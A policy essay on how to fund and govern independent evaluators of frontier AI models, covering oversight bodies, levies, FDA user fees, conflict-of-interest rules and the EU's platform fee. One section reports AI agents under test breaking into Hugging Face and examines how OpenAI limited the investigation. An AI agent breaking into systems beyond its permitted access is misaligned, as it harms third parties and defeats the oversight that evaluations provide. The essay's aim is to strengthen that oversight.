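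National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that in March the SEC advertised jobs in a new group that would investigate auditors, and suggests that the SEC could displace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. A practical argument for this change is that the PCAOB must keep its investigations confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, complained that audit firms drag cases out to delay disclosure for years.

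The new board is also reconsidering its rules. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026), Logothetis told staff to ask the public which parts of QC 1000, a delayed standard for audit firms' internal quality controls, might be unnecessary. He also wants to reassess the inspection programme and perhaps automate some of it.

A compulsory levy can therefore protect an overseer from the firms it inspects but leave it exposed to the government. To reduce this exposure for an AI overseer, Congress could set the fee by a formula in law, so officials could not reduce the budget each year. It could also allow the government to dismiss board members only for misconduct. Both protections would also make it harder to remove a board that wasted money or did its job badly.

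### An overseer for AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit could withdraw accreditation from poor evaluators, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They hope a private body could change its methods as quickly as the industry changes. They also call for evaluators to disclose their financial ties and for waiting periods when people move between developers and evaluators. They see oversight as only part of the answer to the conflict of interest, and want urgent work on ways to make evaluators less dependent on the firms they assess.

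Such a body could stop evaluators from doing obviously inadequate work. It could require them to keep records of every test, then check whether they ran the tests they reported and whether their evidence supported their conclusions. It could also compare evaluators with one another, which no single developer can easily do. Raji and colleagues found written standards in nearly all the audit systems they surveyed, so an overseer that produced usable standards for AI would fill an important gap.

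The overseer would also deter leniency only if it checked enough reports and punished evaluators severely enough. In the earlier example, an evaluator expected to lose $600,000 next year by writing a harsh report. Suppose the overseer reviews one report in five and recognises half of the lenient ones it reviews. A lenient evaluator then has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so the punishment would have to cost it $6 million to cancel the gain. The PCAOB's penalties in 2025 averaged about $476,000 per case. Fines of that size alone would not be enough, though some of those cases involved individuals, and the PCAOB can also bar a firm from auditing.

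An AI overseer could check a larger share of the work because there are few frontier models. If it reviewed every report and still recognised half of the lenient ones, a punishment costing $1.2 million would cancel the gain from leniency. Reviewers would be hard to find, however. The PCAOB budgeted for 945 employees in 2025, while all of AI evaluation has only a few hundred specialists. An overseer that hired 50 good specialists would take many of them from the evaluators it was meant to improve.

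The overseer would also have trouble recognising when an evaluator had stopped searching too early. A PCAOB inspector can ask whether the auditor counted the stock or confirmed a bank balance, because auditing standards describe the evidence auditors need. No comparable standard specifies how many hours an evaluator should spend looking for deception in a new model. Until one does, the overseer could punish an evaluator for poor records more easily than for poor judgement.

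Company auditors also have a right to see their client's books, and the PCAOB's inspectors can examine the auditor's files. Raji and colleagues found that every established audit system they surveyed had some way to give auditors access to confidential information, whereas outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get it. An overseer could not make up for a developer's refusal to give evaluators that access.

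The developer would still choose the evaluator, as it would under licensing, unless a fund or a public body did so. If a fund chose, the overseer would still be useful for checking that evaluators on a fixed fee had done the work.

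## Who runs the fund, and how developers could still influence it

Pooling the money stops a developer from cutting an evaluator's fee, but someone still has to set the fund's budget, choose the tests and arrange access to the models. Critics can therefore object that a pooled fund only moves the bias from the evaluators to the body that pays them. American drug regulation is a good test of this objection, because drug companies pay compulsory fees to their regulator and renegotiate the terms every five years.

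### Drug-approval fees in the United States

Until 1992, taxpayers alone paid for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) made companies contribute. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, puts the fee for one application at $100,000 in 1993. By the 2025 financial year, the fee was $4.3 million for an application that needed clinical data, plus an annual programme fee of just over $400,000, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. The FDA now gets about half of its budget from fees of various kinds.

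A single company has little power over its bill, but the industry as a whole can bargain because the fees expire. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the FDA will need new legislation to keep collecting fees after the current law expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates a "commitment letter" with the industry that sets out what the agency will do in return for the money. The FDA must send the next letter to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

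The industry gets far more of the FDA's time in these talks than anyone else. The latest letter took 127 negotiating sessions (Orelli 2026, *BIO 2026*). Patient and consumer groups had their seventh meeting on 20 May 2026, a half-hour session in which officials confirmed that the negotiations were over (FDA 2026). The gap exists partly because the industry talks were split among technical subgroups. But the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, which lists many of the sessions, shows that the subgroups discussed important matters, such as the agency's financial reserve and an industry counterproposal on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

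The government also uses the deadline. The FDA proposed lower fees to encourage drug development in the United States. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) suggested that the White House and Congress would probably use the renewal as a bargaining chip. An expiry date gives leverage to anyone who can delay the renewal, including politicians with no complaint about how the FDA reviews drugs.

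### Did faster reviews become less careful?

The fees were meant to speed up reviews, and reviews did get much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products approved between 1980 and 2022, reports that the median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 Act and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Congress also created quicker routes to approval during those years, so the fees don't explain the whole drop. The review for emergency physicians gives better evidence of their effect, reporting that the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the Act.

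The same review reports that the FDA approved 60% of the drugs it examined in the early 1990s and 80% by 2000. Reviewers may have become more lenient, but companies may also have learned to submit better applications.

Evidence on safety is less clear. *How safe are new drugs?* examined drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 and found that 4.2% were later withdrawn from sale, with no change in that share over time. But reports of side effects rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107%. One possible explanation is that monitoring improved while the original reviews became less strict, leaving withdrawals unchanged. The study did not compare reviews with and without fees, so it is only indirect evidence about the American system.

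The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of technology companies' power, argues that the fees weaken the FDA by making it answerable to the companies it reviews. Those companies receive regular reports on how the agency spent their money and whether it met its deadlines.

Defenders can reply that the bargaining is fairly open and that Congress makes the final decision. The FDA publishes minutes that record where it and the industry disagreed, as RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* notes. The American Action Forum points to another safeguard, which lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps tax funding above a set level. This stops legislators from replacing public money with fees. The same rule would be risky for a new AI fund, however, because a cut in its tax funding could end the levy too.

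The record partly supports the argument about capture, an industry's control over its regulator. Drug companies paid for speed and got it, but whether they also bought leniency is much less certain. AI developers would have similar reasons to ask for short tests, since every week of testing can delay a release. An evaluator with a tight deadline might end an open-ended search too early, even if nobody had asked for a lenient report.

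A budget formula in law, suggested earlier as protection against politicians, would also prevent this bargaining if the formula had no expiry date. Legislators could still schedule a public review every five years, and the levy would continue while they debated. Developers could comment on a draft budget at the same time as everyone else. The fund could measure its work by what the evaluators examined as well as how quickly they finished.

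### Board seats and the choice of tests

Developers could also gain influence through the fund's board. A majority of public members, like FINRA's, helps only if those members stay independent of the industry. A safer design would give developers no votes. They could sit on an advisory committee that publishes its minutes, so the board could learn from them without needing their agreement.

Membership rules can also prevent one group from dominating. The European Union's scientific panel on AI has 60 independent experts, with no more than three from any one country, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An evaluation fund could similarly limit the number of former employees of any one developer.

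The choice of tests is harder to protect from developers' influence because developers know their models best, and a commissioning body that didn't consult them would miss useful information. Developers should be able to suggest tests and correct technical mistakes, but the body should make the final choice and keep some tests secret. It could also reserve part of its budget for tests that evaluators propose, in case both it and the developers have overlooked a danger.

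### Who paid for METR's investigation of OpenAI?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate. The Next Web wrote that the subject of the investigation, its main tool and its funder "were the same company".

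The investigators' report mostly supports this account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that METR took no payment for the assessment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore paid for the computing but not for METR's work, so calling OpenAI the funder is slightly too broad.

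A levy could easily have paid the $400,000, but it could not have secured other things the investigators needed, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and permission to run OpenAI's models at unusually high volumes. OpenAI also decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover. The company excluded earlier incidents in training, although the whole episode had lasted about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

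OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that they disclose in the report anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

They also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their main findings. The admission is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure to keep its access even when the developer pays it no fee.

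Free computing can also influence which tools an evaluator uses. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. The Next Web reports that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. A fund could pay for another company's model, but OpenAI might refuse to let a rival process its confidential records. The fund could avoid that problem by running an openly available model on its own computers, if the model were good enough.

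### Access under different agreements

METR's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI show how much an evaluator's access can vary when its funding stays the same. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

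OpenAI's agreements with four research groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), announced in November, are more restrictive. METR's first assessment covers one large training run and is narrower than METR had proposed, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) If the law let developers keep this power, the commissioning body could choose an evaluator under a levy, but the developer could still reject that evaluator's most critical researchers.

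Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

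A law requiring developers to give evaluators access could follow METR's list of what an investigation needs. According to The Decoder, the list includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A developer could object to an individual evaluator over a specific conflict of interest or security risk, but the commissioning body would decide. Developers could also have to supply computing power on request, and the fund would pay a published price for it.

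Employees would need protection as well. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, employees are less likely to speak candidly if they don't know what they may safely share.

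### Jobs, threats to leave and lawsuits

An evaluator may be lenient because it hopes to work for a developer later. AI Now gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, who joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. Regulators who expect such offers have a reason to keep companies happy, though the example does not show that Gottlieb favoured Pfizer while in office. Evaluators may also own shares in a developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares immediately.

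A developer can also offer to buy the whole organisation. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Conflict-of-interest rules should therefore cover takeover talks and investments as well as individual jobs.

Making evaluators wait before joining a developer they have assessed would reduce this pressure, but it would make recruitment harder unless the fund paid them while they waited. Suppose a $100 million fund supports 50 specialists who earn $400,000 each, and ten leave every year for developers. Paying all ten for a year would cost $4 million, or 4% of the fund. That seems affordable, although the fund would still lose their skills.

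Developers could also threaten to leave a country or challenge its rules in court. The threat to leave is weaker if the law applies to every model sold there, wherever the company has its offices. AI Now attributes much of the FDA's strength to its power to keep a drug off the market. A threat to leave would be more credible against a small country or a single American state, because the developer would lose fewer customers.

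A developer can benefit from a lawsuit it expects to lose, because the commissioning body may accept weaker tests to avoid years of delay. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, US courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. AI Now recommends giving any new agency its powers in explicit terms. For an evaluation fund, the law should specify what access the body can demand and require developers to keep paying and admitting evaluators during a case, unless a court orders otherwise.

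### The danger of a single buyer

An evaluator that no longer depends on developers may come to depend on the body that commissions its work. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost an evaluator $600,000 in expected income from one of its $2 million contracts. If one fund paid for all five of an evaluator's $2 million contracts, even slightly displeasing the fund would matter, because a drop of six percentage points in the chance of being rehired would cost the evaluator the same amount.

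The commissioning body might prefer alarming reports to mild ones, because alarming findings could seem to justify a larger budget. It might also dislike a report that exposed its own mistakes, such as a danger that the previous year's tests should have caught. If the government wanted an important model released, the body might prefer not to hear about any serious danger.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues are more optimistic in *Public vs Private Bodies*. In their comparison, auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work so that it will choose them again. But they call this picture idealised, and it depends on the public body wanting good work and being able to recognise it.

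Random assignment would help because officials could not quietly reward an agreeable evaluator with more contracts. The body should also have to give written reasons before dropping an evaluator from the list, and the evaluator should be able to appeal to somebody outside the fund. Evaluators should be free to take money from charities and foreign governments, so that they would still have some income if they lost work over a dispute with the fund. They could also publish their findings without the commissioning body's approval, subject to the same limits on confidential information that apply to developers.

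### Three possible hosts

A regulator, a separate public body or a non-profit could run the fund. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. All three conditions plausibly apply to frontier AI. However, Stein and colleagues described common practice and did not measure which arrangement works best.

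| Host | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Protected from developers' money, but exposed to politicians and to embarrassment over its own decisions | May struggle to match private pay | Slow to hire and sign contracts, but can act on findings immediately | Staff can obtain security clearance |
| Separate public body | Further from the regulator's decisions; still exposed to politicians unless members have fixed terms | Can pay more if the law allows it | Slow to set up | Staff can obtain security clearance |
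| Non-profit | Further from politicians, but easier for developers to influence through its board | Freest to set its own pay | Quickest to start | Needs government clearance to handle classified findings |

A separate public body seems best placed to hold the money and choose the evaluators. The regulator would enforce access and act on the reports, so it would not be commissioning evidence against its own decisions. The main drawback is delay, because a government would have to set up another organisation. Britain avoided this delay with its gambling levy by using existing commissioners, and an AI fund could likewise start inside a public research funder.

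The body could hire private evaluators for only some of the work. Stein and colleagues recommend that public employees take part in the most sensitive tests, which require access to a model's internal workings, while private evaluators do black-box tests and review developers' governance. That might require hundreds of public employees in a market as large as the United States. Because specialists are scarce, a government would have to build this team gradually and train many of its members.

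Officials will have to keep some findings secret, but secrecy could hide their mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings shared confidentially with the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They warn that governments tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. An outside reviewer with security clearance could check that officials had not classified a report merely because it embarrassed them.

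### A workable set of rules

The rules below address the main ways developers or the commissioning body could influence the results. Some are supported by experiments, others by past failures or by reasoning alone.

| Rule | How it could work | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Random or rotating assignment | Two evaluators per developer, serving overlapping two-year terms; a draw among qualified evaluators fills each vacancy | Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
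| Fixed fees | A published fee for each kind of test, high enough to cover staff, security and computing | Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| Repeat checks | A second team repeats a random 20% of fixed tests; hidden faults check open-ended searches | Gujarat trial for repeated readings; reasoning for hidden faults |
| Multi-year budgets | A formula in permanent law, with a reserve to cover late payments | Experience of Italian research funding and American drug fees; no direct test |
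| Published reports | A public summary of every evaluation, including tests the evaluator could not run; redactions only on listed grounds | Anthropic's agreement with METR; effects unknown |
| Conflict rules | No shares in developers or other paid work for them; a paid waiting period before taking a job with one | Arthur Andersen's work for Enron; reasoning for the waiting period |
| Appeals | Developers can challenge factual errors and disclosures; evaluators can challenge removal from the list | Reasoning |

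The Gujarat pollution trial tested random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks together, so a government should be wary of adopting only one of them. Overlapping terms, which the trial did not test, would let a departing evaluator pass on its knowledge of a developer's systems to its successor.

Appeals need a time limit so that developers cannot use them to delay a report. A developer might get 14 days to identify an error or a trade secret, and an independent panel would then decide. The panel could order a correction, but it could not soften the evaluator's judgement or delay an urgent warning to the regulator.

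The fund could test some of the untested rules itself. For example, it could secretly give two evaluators the same model with a hidden fault, allow one twice as much time, and repeat this across many tests. If the evaluators with more time found many more faults, the fund would have a strong case against developers' demands for faster reviews.

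## Setting the levy, and who ends up paying it

A cost-recovery levy starts with the fund's budget and works backwards to a rate:

rate = B / (X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + … + X<sub>n</sub>)

Here B is the budget and each X is one firm's levy base, such as its revenue. A firm's bill is the rate multiplied by its base. If the budget is $100 million and the bases add up to $150 billion, the rate is about 0.067%, so a firm owes about $667 for every $1 million of its base.

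The PCAOB divides its fee in this way, based on stock-market value. Britain's gambling levy and Italy's levy on drug promotion instead fix the rate in advance, so their income rises and falls with the industry and may not match the cost of the work.

### Choosing the base

| Levy base | Ease of measurement | Main way to avoid it | Stability | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI | Good for specialist developers; a large group's AI revenue is a matter of judgement | Booking AI income under another product | Fairly steady, except in fast-growing firms | Weak; misses models that earn nothing |
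| Training compute | Depends on the developer's own records | Splitting a training run into parts | Jumps in years with a large run | Closest of the five |
| Capital spending | Good for listed companies' totals; poor for the AI share | Renting computers | Swings with investment booms | Indirect |
| Charge per model | Easy once the law defines a new model | Calling a new model an update | Depends on release schedules | Some; treats all covered models alike |
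| Flat fee | Very easy | Staying below the threshold for payment | Very steady | None |

Revenue is the most practical base because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But a developer could train a dangerous model, use it only internally and earn nothing from it.

A levy based on training compute would cover that model. In 2023, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax based on a model's number of parameters (the values set in training) multiplied by the amount of training data, a rough measure of the computing involved. They would also count data from earlier stages of training, because developers might otherwise train a model in several small stages to stay under the exemption for small models. They also expected some developers to change a single parameter and present the result as a new model. To check the figures, they would require developers to keep processor logs for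 at least a year.

They wanted to slow AI development, so their rates are no guide to cost recovery. In their example, the tax on ChatGPT is $1 billion, which they put at 200 times the cost of training it. One reader objected that carbon taxes suit cases like driving, where many people each do harm roughly in proportion to their emissions. The danger from AI may not rise in proportion to the computing used. As training becomes more efficient, the same amount of computing will also produce a more capable model.

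Testing costs rise with the number of models, which is an argument for charging per model. However, such a charge would penalise a developer that releases several cautious improvements instead of one large one.

The best compromise is probably to use compute to decide which companies pay the levy and AI revenue to decide how much they pay. With a small minimum charge, a start-up that trains an enormous model before it has any customers would still pay something.

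### The 0.05 percent proposal

Koivula and Tlaie would fix the rate instead of the budget. At their example rate of 0.05 percent of capital spending, a company that spends $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. They compare these sums with the average audit fees of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index.

They describe the base as capital spending related to general-purpose AI, but their range appears to cover the companies' total capital spending. That total can include warehouses, offices and computers for other businesses. If only half of the $100 billion went to AI, the contribution would fall to $25 million.

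Developers that rent their computers are a larger problem. Suppose one developer spends $20 billion a year on its own data centres, while another spends $1 billion on equipment and $20 billion on renting computers from a cloud company. The first would owe $10 million and the second $500,000, even if they trained equally powerful models. The cloud company would owe the levy on the rented machines only if the scheme covered cloud companies.

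A fairer base would be each developer's yearly computing costs, counting both rent and depreciation (the part of the equipment's price that a company writes off each year). The base would also be steadier, because depreciation spreads the cost of a new data centre over several years.

A fixed rate can also raise far more than a fund needs. A levy of 0.05 percent on the $725 billion that the four largest cloud-computing companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $362.5 million. An evaluation fund would struggle to spend that much well, because the field has only a few hundred specialists.

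### Dividing a $100 million budget

A $100 million fund would be slightly larger than the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is about £66 million, or roughly $89 million at $1.35 to the pound. Mint puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at only $10 million. At $4 million per evaluation, the invented price used earlier, the $100 million fund could pay for 20 evaluations and keep $20 million for running costs and a reserve.

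The table divides that budget among four developers by revenue. The figures for A and B are close to press estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. These estimates are unaudited and annualised, meaning they scale up recent sales to a full year. C and D are invented.

| Developer | Revenue | Bill | Bill if A leaves and the budget stays fixed | Bill if A leaves and the rate stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
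| A | $70 billion | $46.7 million | — | — |
| B | $65 billion | $43.3 million | $81.3 million | $43.3 million |
| C | $12 billion | $8.0 million | $15.0 million | $8.0 million |
| D | $3 billion | $2.0 million | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | $150 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $53.3 million |

If A leaves, either the other developers' bills rise by almost 90 percent or the fund loses nearly half its income. A reserve could cover part of the gap for a year or two while the fund adjusts. A sensible rule would limit how fast any bill can rise and let the government lend the fund the difference, because an evaluator that lays off its specialists may not get them back.

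The choice of year also matters, because a levy based on the previous year's accounts would use much lower figures for developers growing this quickly, and the fastest-growing one would pay less than its current share.

The definition of revenue matters even more when a developer belongs to a large technology group. Suppose a fifth developer belongs to a group with $400 billion of revenue, of which $20 billion comes from AI. If the law counted all the group's revenue, the group would pay $72.7 million and A's bill would fall to $12.7 million. If the law counted only AI revenue, the group would pay $11.8 million and A would pay $41.2 million. The group would therefore have an incentive to argue that a search engine or office program with AI features is not an AI product. The law could reduce such disputes by setting a rule for mixed products, such as counting a fixed fraction of their revenue.

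### New York's charge on cryptocurrency firms

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) uses a more elaborate, two-part formula to charge cryptocurrency companies. Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023) describes a "regulatory component", which is the same for every company, and a "supervisory component", which is higher for larger and more complex ones.

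The supervisory component covers the hours staff spend monitoring companies, processing changes to their business and answering their inquiries. Under *Section 102.2* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, DFS allocates half of those hours by the value of the cryptocurrency each company holds for customers and half by the number of transactions each company carries out in New York. On each measure, DFS sorts companies into three tiers and allocates 5% of the total hours to the small companies, 15% to the medium ones and 30% to the large ones. Companies within a tier split its share equally.

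Suppose supervision costs $10 million a year, including $4 million for those hours, and there are 20 companies. If each company falls into the same tier on both measures, the bills are as follows.

| Tier | Companies | Supervisory component, each | Regulatory component, each | Total bill, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | $40,000 | $300,000 | $340,000 |
| Medium | 6 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
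| Large | 4 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

The equal charge is there because even a small company takes some effort to examine. It also makes a small company here pay more than a third as much as a large one, which could be a heavy burden for a newcomer.

The tiers would work badly for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If only one company in the example were medium-sized, it would pay its tier's whole share, a supervisory component of $1.2 million, which is twice what each of the four large companies would owe. DFS could try to prevent this when it reviews its tier boundaries each year. A charge in direct proportion to revenue would avoid the problem.

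DFS may also bill a company separately for a particular examination or investigation, according to CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation*. To avoid discouraging extra tests, an AI fund could bill developers separately only for costs caused by their own conduct, such as supplying the wrong version of a model.

### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for their own supervision. It applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation:

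1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year.
2. It divides that cost among the services in proportion to their users in the EU, allowing for services that the rules cover for only part of the year.
3. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of the worldwide profit of its group in the previous financial year.
4. It moves whatever the capped companies do not pay to the remaining companies, and repeats this until nothing is left over.

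The 0.05% is a cap on what a company pays, whereas Koivula and Tlaie's figure is a rate. The cap protects companies from a charge they cannot afford, but it also means that a loss-making company pays nothing, however many users it has.

That soon caused a dispute. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* lists early bills of €22 million for Google, about €11 million for Meta and €3.9 million for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. X, Amazon and Snapchat owed almost nothing because they made little or no profit. Meta complained that loss-making companies could avoid paying even if they had more users or made more work for the regulator. The complaint was reasonable, since profit has little to do with how much supervision a platform needs.

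Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* that the total charge rose from €45 million for 2024 to €58 million for 2025. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission expected to spend €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. It will subtract the surplus of nearly €15.7 million from its estimate for 2027, so companies that joined the scheme after 2024 will benefit from money that others overpaid.

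### The General Court's ruling

TikTok and Meta each challenged their fees for 2023. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the user numbers that platforms report themselves. The Commission had instead applied a common method to estimates from two outside data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use a common method of counting users, because the platforms had counted theirs in different ways and the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But the Commission had put the method in an annex to the bill it sent each company, and the court held that a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act. This is a form of EU legislation on which the Commission must consult national experts, and the European Parliament and the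 Council can object to it.

The court annulled both companies' bills on 10 September 2025 without examining TikTok's other complaints. But it found no error in the duty to pay, and it feared that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without money for supervision. It therefore kept the bills in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final.

The Commission appealed in both cases, so those 12 months could not start while the appeals were pending. It filed the appeal in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. In February, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had given the work on a new method a lower priority. The court challenges were still pending in August, according to Brandstätter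 (2026) in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*.

The number of lawsuits over the fee grew. Euronews (2025) counted five in March 2025, from Meta, TikTok and Google. A year later the Commission listed eleven, including new ones from Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) notes that the companies now also dispute the use of a whole group's profits to calculate the cap. All of them still paid their 2025 bills on time. Lawsuits need not cut off a fund's income if companies have to pay while their cases are pending.

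OpenAI will come under the same system. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. A designation takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the company, so OpenAI's first fee should come in 2027. The fee will be zero if OpenAI's group made no profit in the previous financial year.

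A profit cap would be a serious mistake in an AI evaluation levy. To raise $100 million under a 0.05% cap, developers would need combined profits of at least $200 billion. The EU can shift the unpaid share to profitable companies such as Google, but a fund that relied mainly on fast-growing, loss-making developers might have nobody left to charge. A cap based on revenue would protect small developers without this risk.

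### Who bears the cost

The company that pays a levy may recover some of it by charging customers more. In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. Economists measure this with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, E<sub>S</sub>, is the percentage increase in the amount that sellers offer when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, E<sub>D</sub>, measures the change in the amount that buyers want, and the formula ignores its minus sign:

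buyers' share of the levy = E<sub>S</sub> / (E<sub>S</sub> + |E<sub>D</sub>|)

Suppose a 1% price rise makes developers offer 2% more of a service and customers buy 1% less. Customers then bear 2 / (2 + 1), or two-thirds, of the levy. At the 0.067% rate from the $100 million example, the levy on a $20 monthly subscription is about 1.3 cents. The customer would pay 0.9 cents of that, and the developer's owners, staff and suppliers would bear the rest.

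If customers would readily switch to another product, E<sub>D</sub> is larger and the developer absorbs more of the levy. The formula is only a rough guide for frontier AI because it assumes many competing sellers. A monopolist with constant costs and a straight-line demand curve would pass on half of a small charge per sale. With other demand curves, it could pass on more than the whole charge.

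Cost recovery weakens the effect on prices further, especially for large developers. If developer A in the earlier table sells another $1 billion of services, its base grows but the rate falls, because the levy still has to raise only $100 million. A's bill rises by about $350,000, compared with $667,000 under a fixed rate. D's bill rises by about $650,000 for the same extra sales, so A has less reason than D to add the levy to its prices.

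A flat fee stays the same however much a developer sells, so it gives the developer no direct reason to raise prices. The developer's owners would bear the cost unless the fee drove some competitors out of the market. The same is largely true of a charge on a completed training run, although the developer might respond by training fewer models later.

Amazon and Google responded to digital services taxes, which are taxes on revenue, by charging sellers and advertisers more. Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces in April 2020. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% that September, and Google began adding 2% to bills for advertisements shown in Britain in November. Amazon had already raised its fees for French sellers by 3% in 2019, after France introduced a 3% tax.

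These companies evidently try to pass on the whole charge, but their announcements don't prove that customers bore all of it. Google sells many advertisements by auction, so advertisers can lower their bids to allow for the surcharge. Sellers on Amazon may also pass part of the cost to shoppers by raising prices.

The British tax is 30 times the 0.067% rate in the example, so an AI levy might be too small for developers to list separately on a bill. The levy can still succeed if customers pay some of it, because people who use a hazardous product can reasonably share the cost of checking it. Making developers alone pay would be harder, since no law can easily stop them from raising their prices.

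### Newcomers and thresholds

Established developers can usually absorb a new charge more easily than newcomers. How much harder a levy is on newcomers depends mostly on its base. In the four-developer example, D pays $2 million on revenue of $3 billion, which is unlikely to put it out of business. A flat fee would cost each developer $25 million, or 0.83% of D's revenue and 0.04% of A's.

A charge on training compute could also favour the companies that arrived first. Sammet and Wale acknowledge that developers with existing models would keep an advantage because the tax could not apply to completed training. A new company would have to pay the tax on a training run before earning anything from the model. At the rates in their proposal, that could keep newcomers out of the market. At cost-recovery rates the effect would be much smaller, but it could still hurt a start-up that has raised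 just enough money for one large run.

Exempting small firms creates a different problem at the threshold. New York's AI law charges only developers with revenue above $500 million. At a rate of 0.067%, a firm that grew from $499 million to $501 million would go from owing nothing to owing about $334,000. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid that, although some might delay recording a sale. The law could remove this incentive by charging only the revenue above $500 million, so that the firm with $501 million would owe less than $700. This would make little difference to the other developers.

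A levy proportional to revenue therefore seems a minor barrier to entry. Any launch delay and the staff needed to deal with evaluators would probably cost a newcomer more.

### Developers that give their models away

Open-weight developers let anyone download their models' weights, and they may earn little from the models. Suppose such a developer has revenue of $100 million but performs 10% of the industry's training compute. A revenue levy of 0.067% would cost it about $67,000 a year, while a compute levy would cost it 10% of the fund's $100 million budget, or $10 million. A bill that large could lead the developer to stop publishing its models or to train smaller ones.

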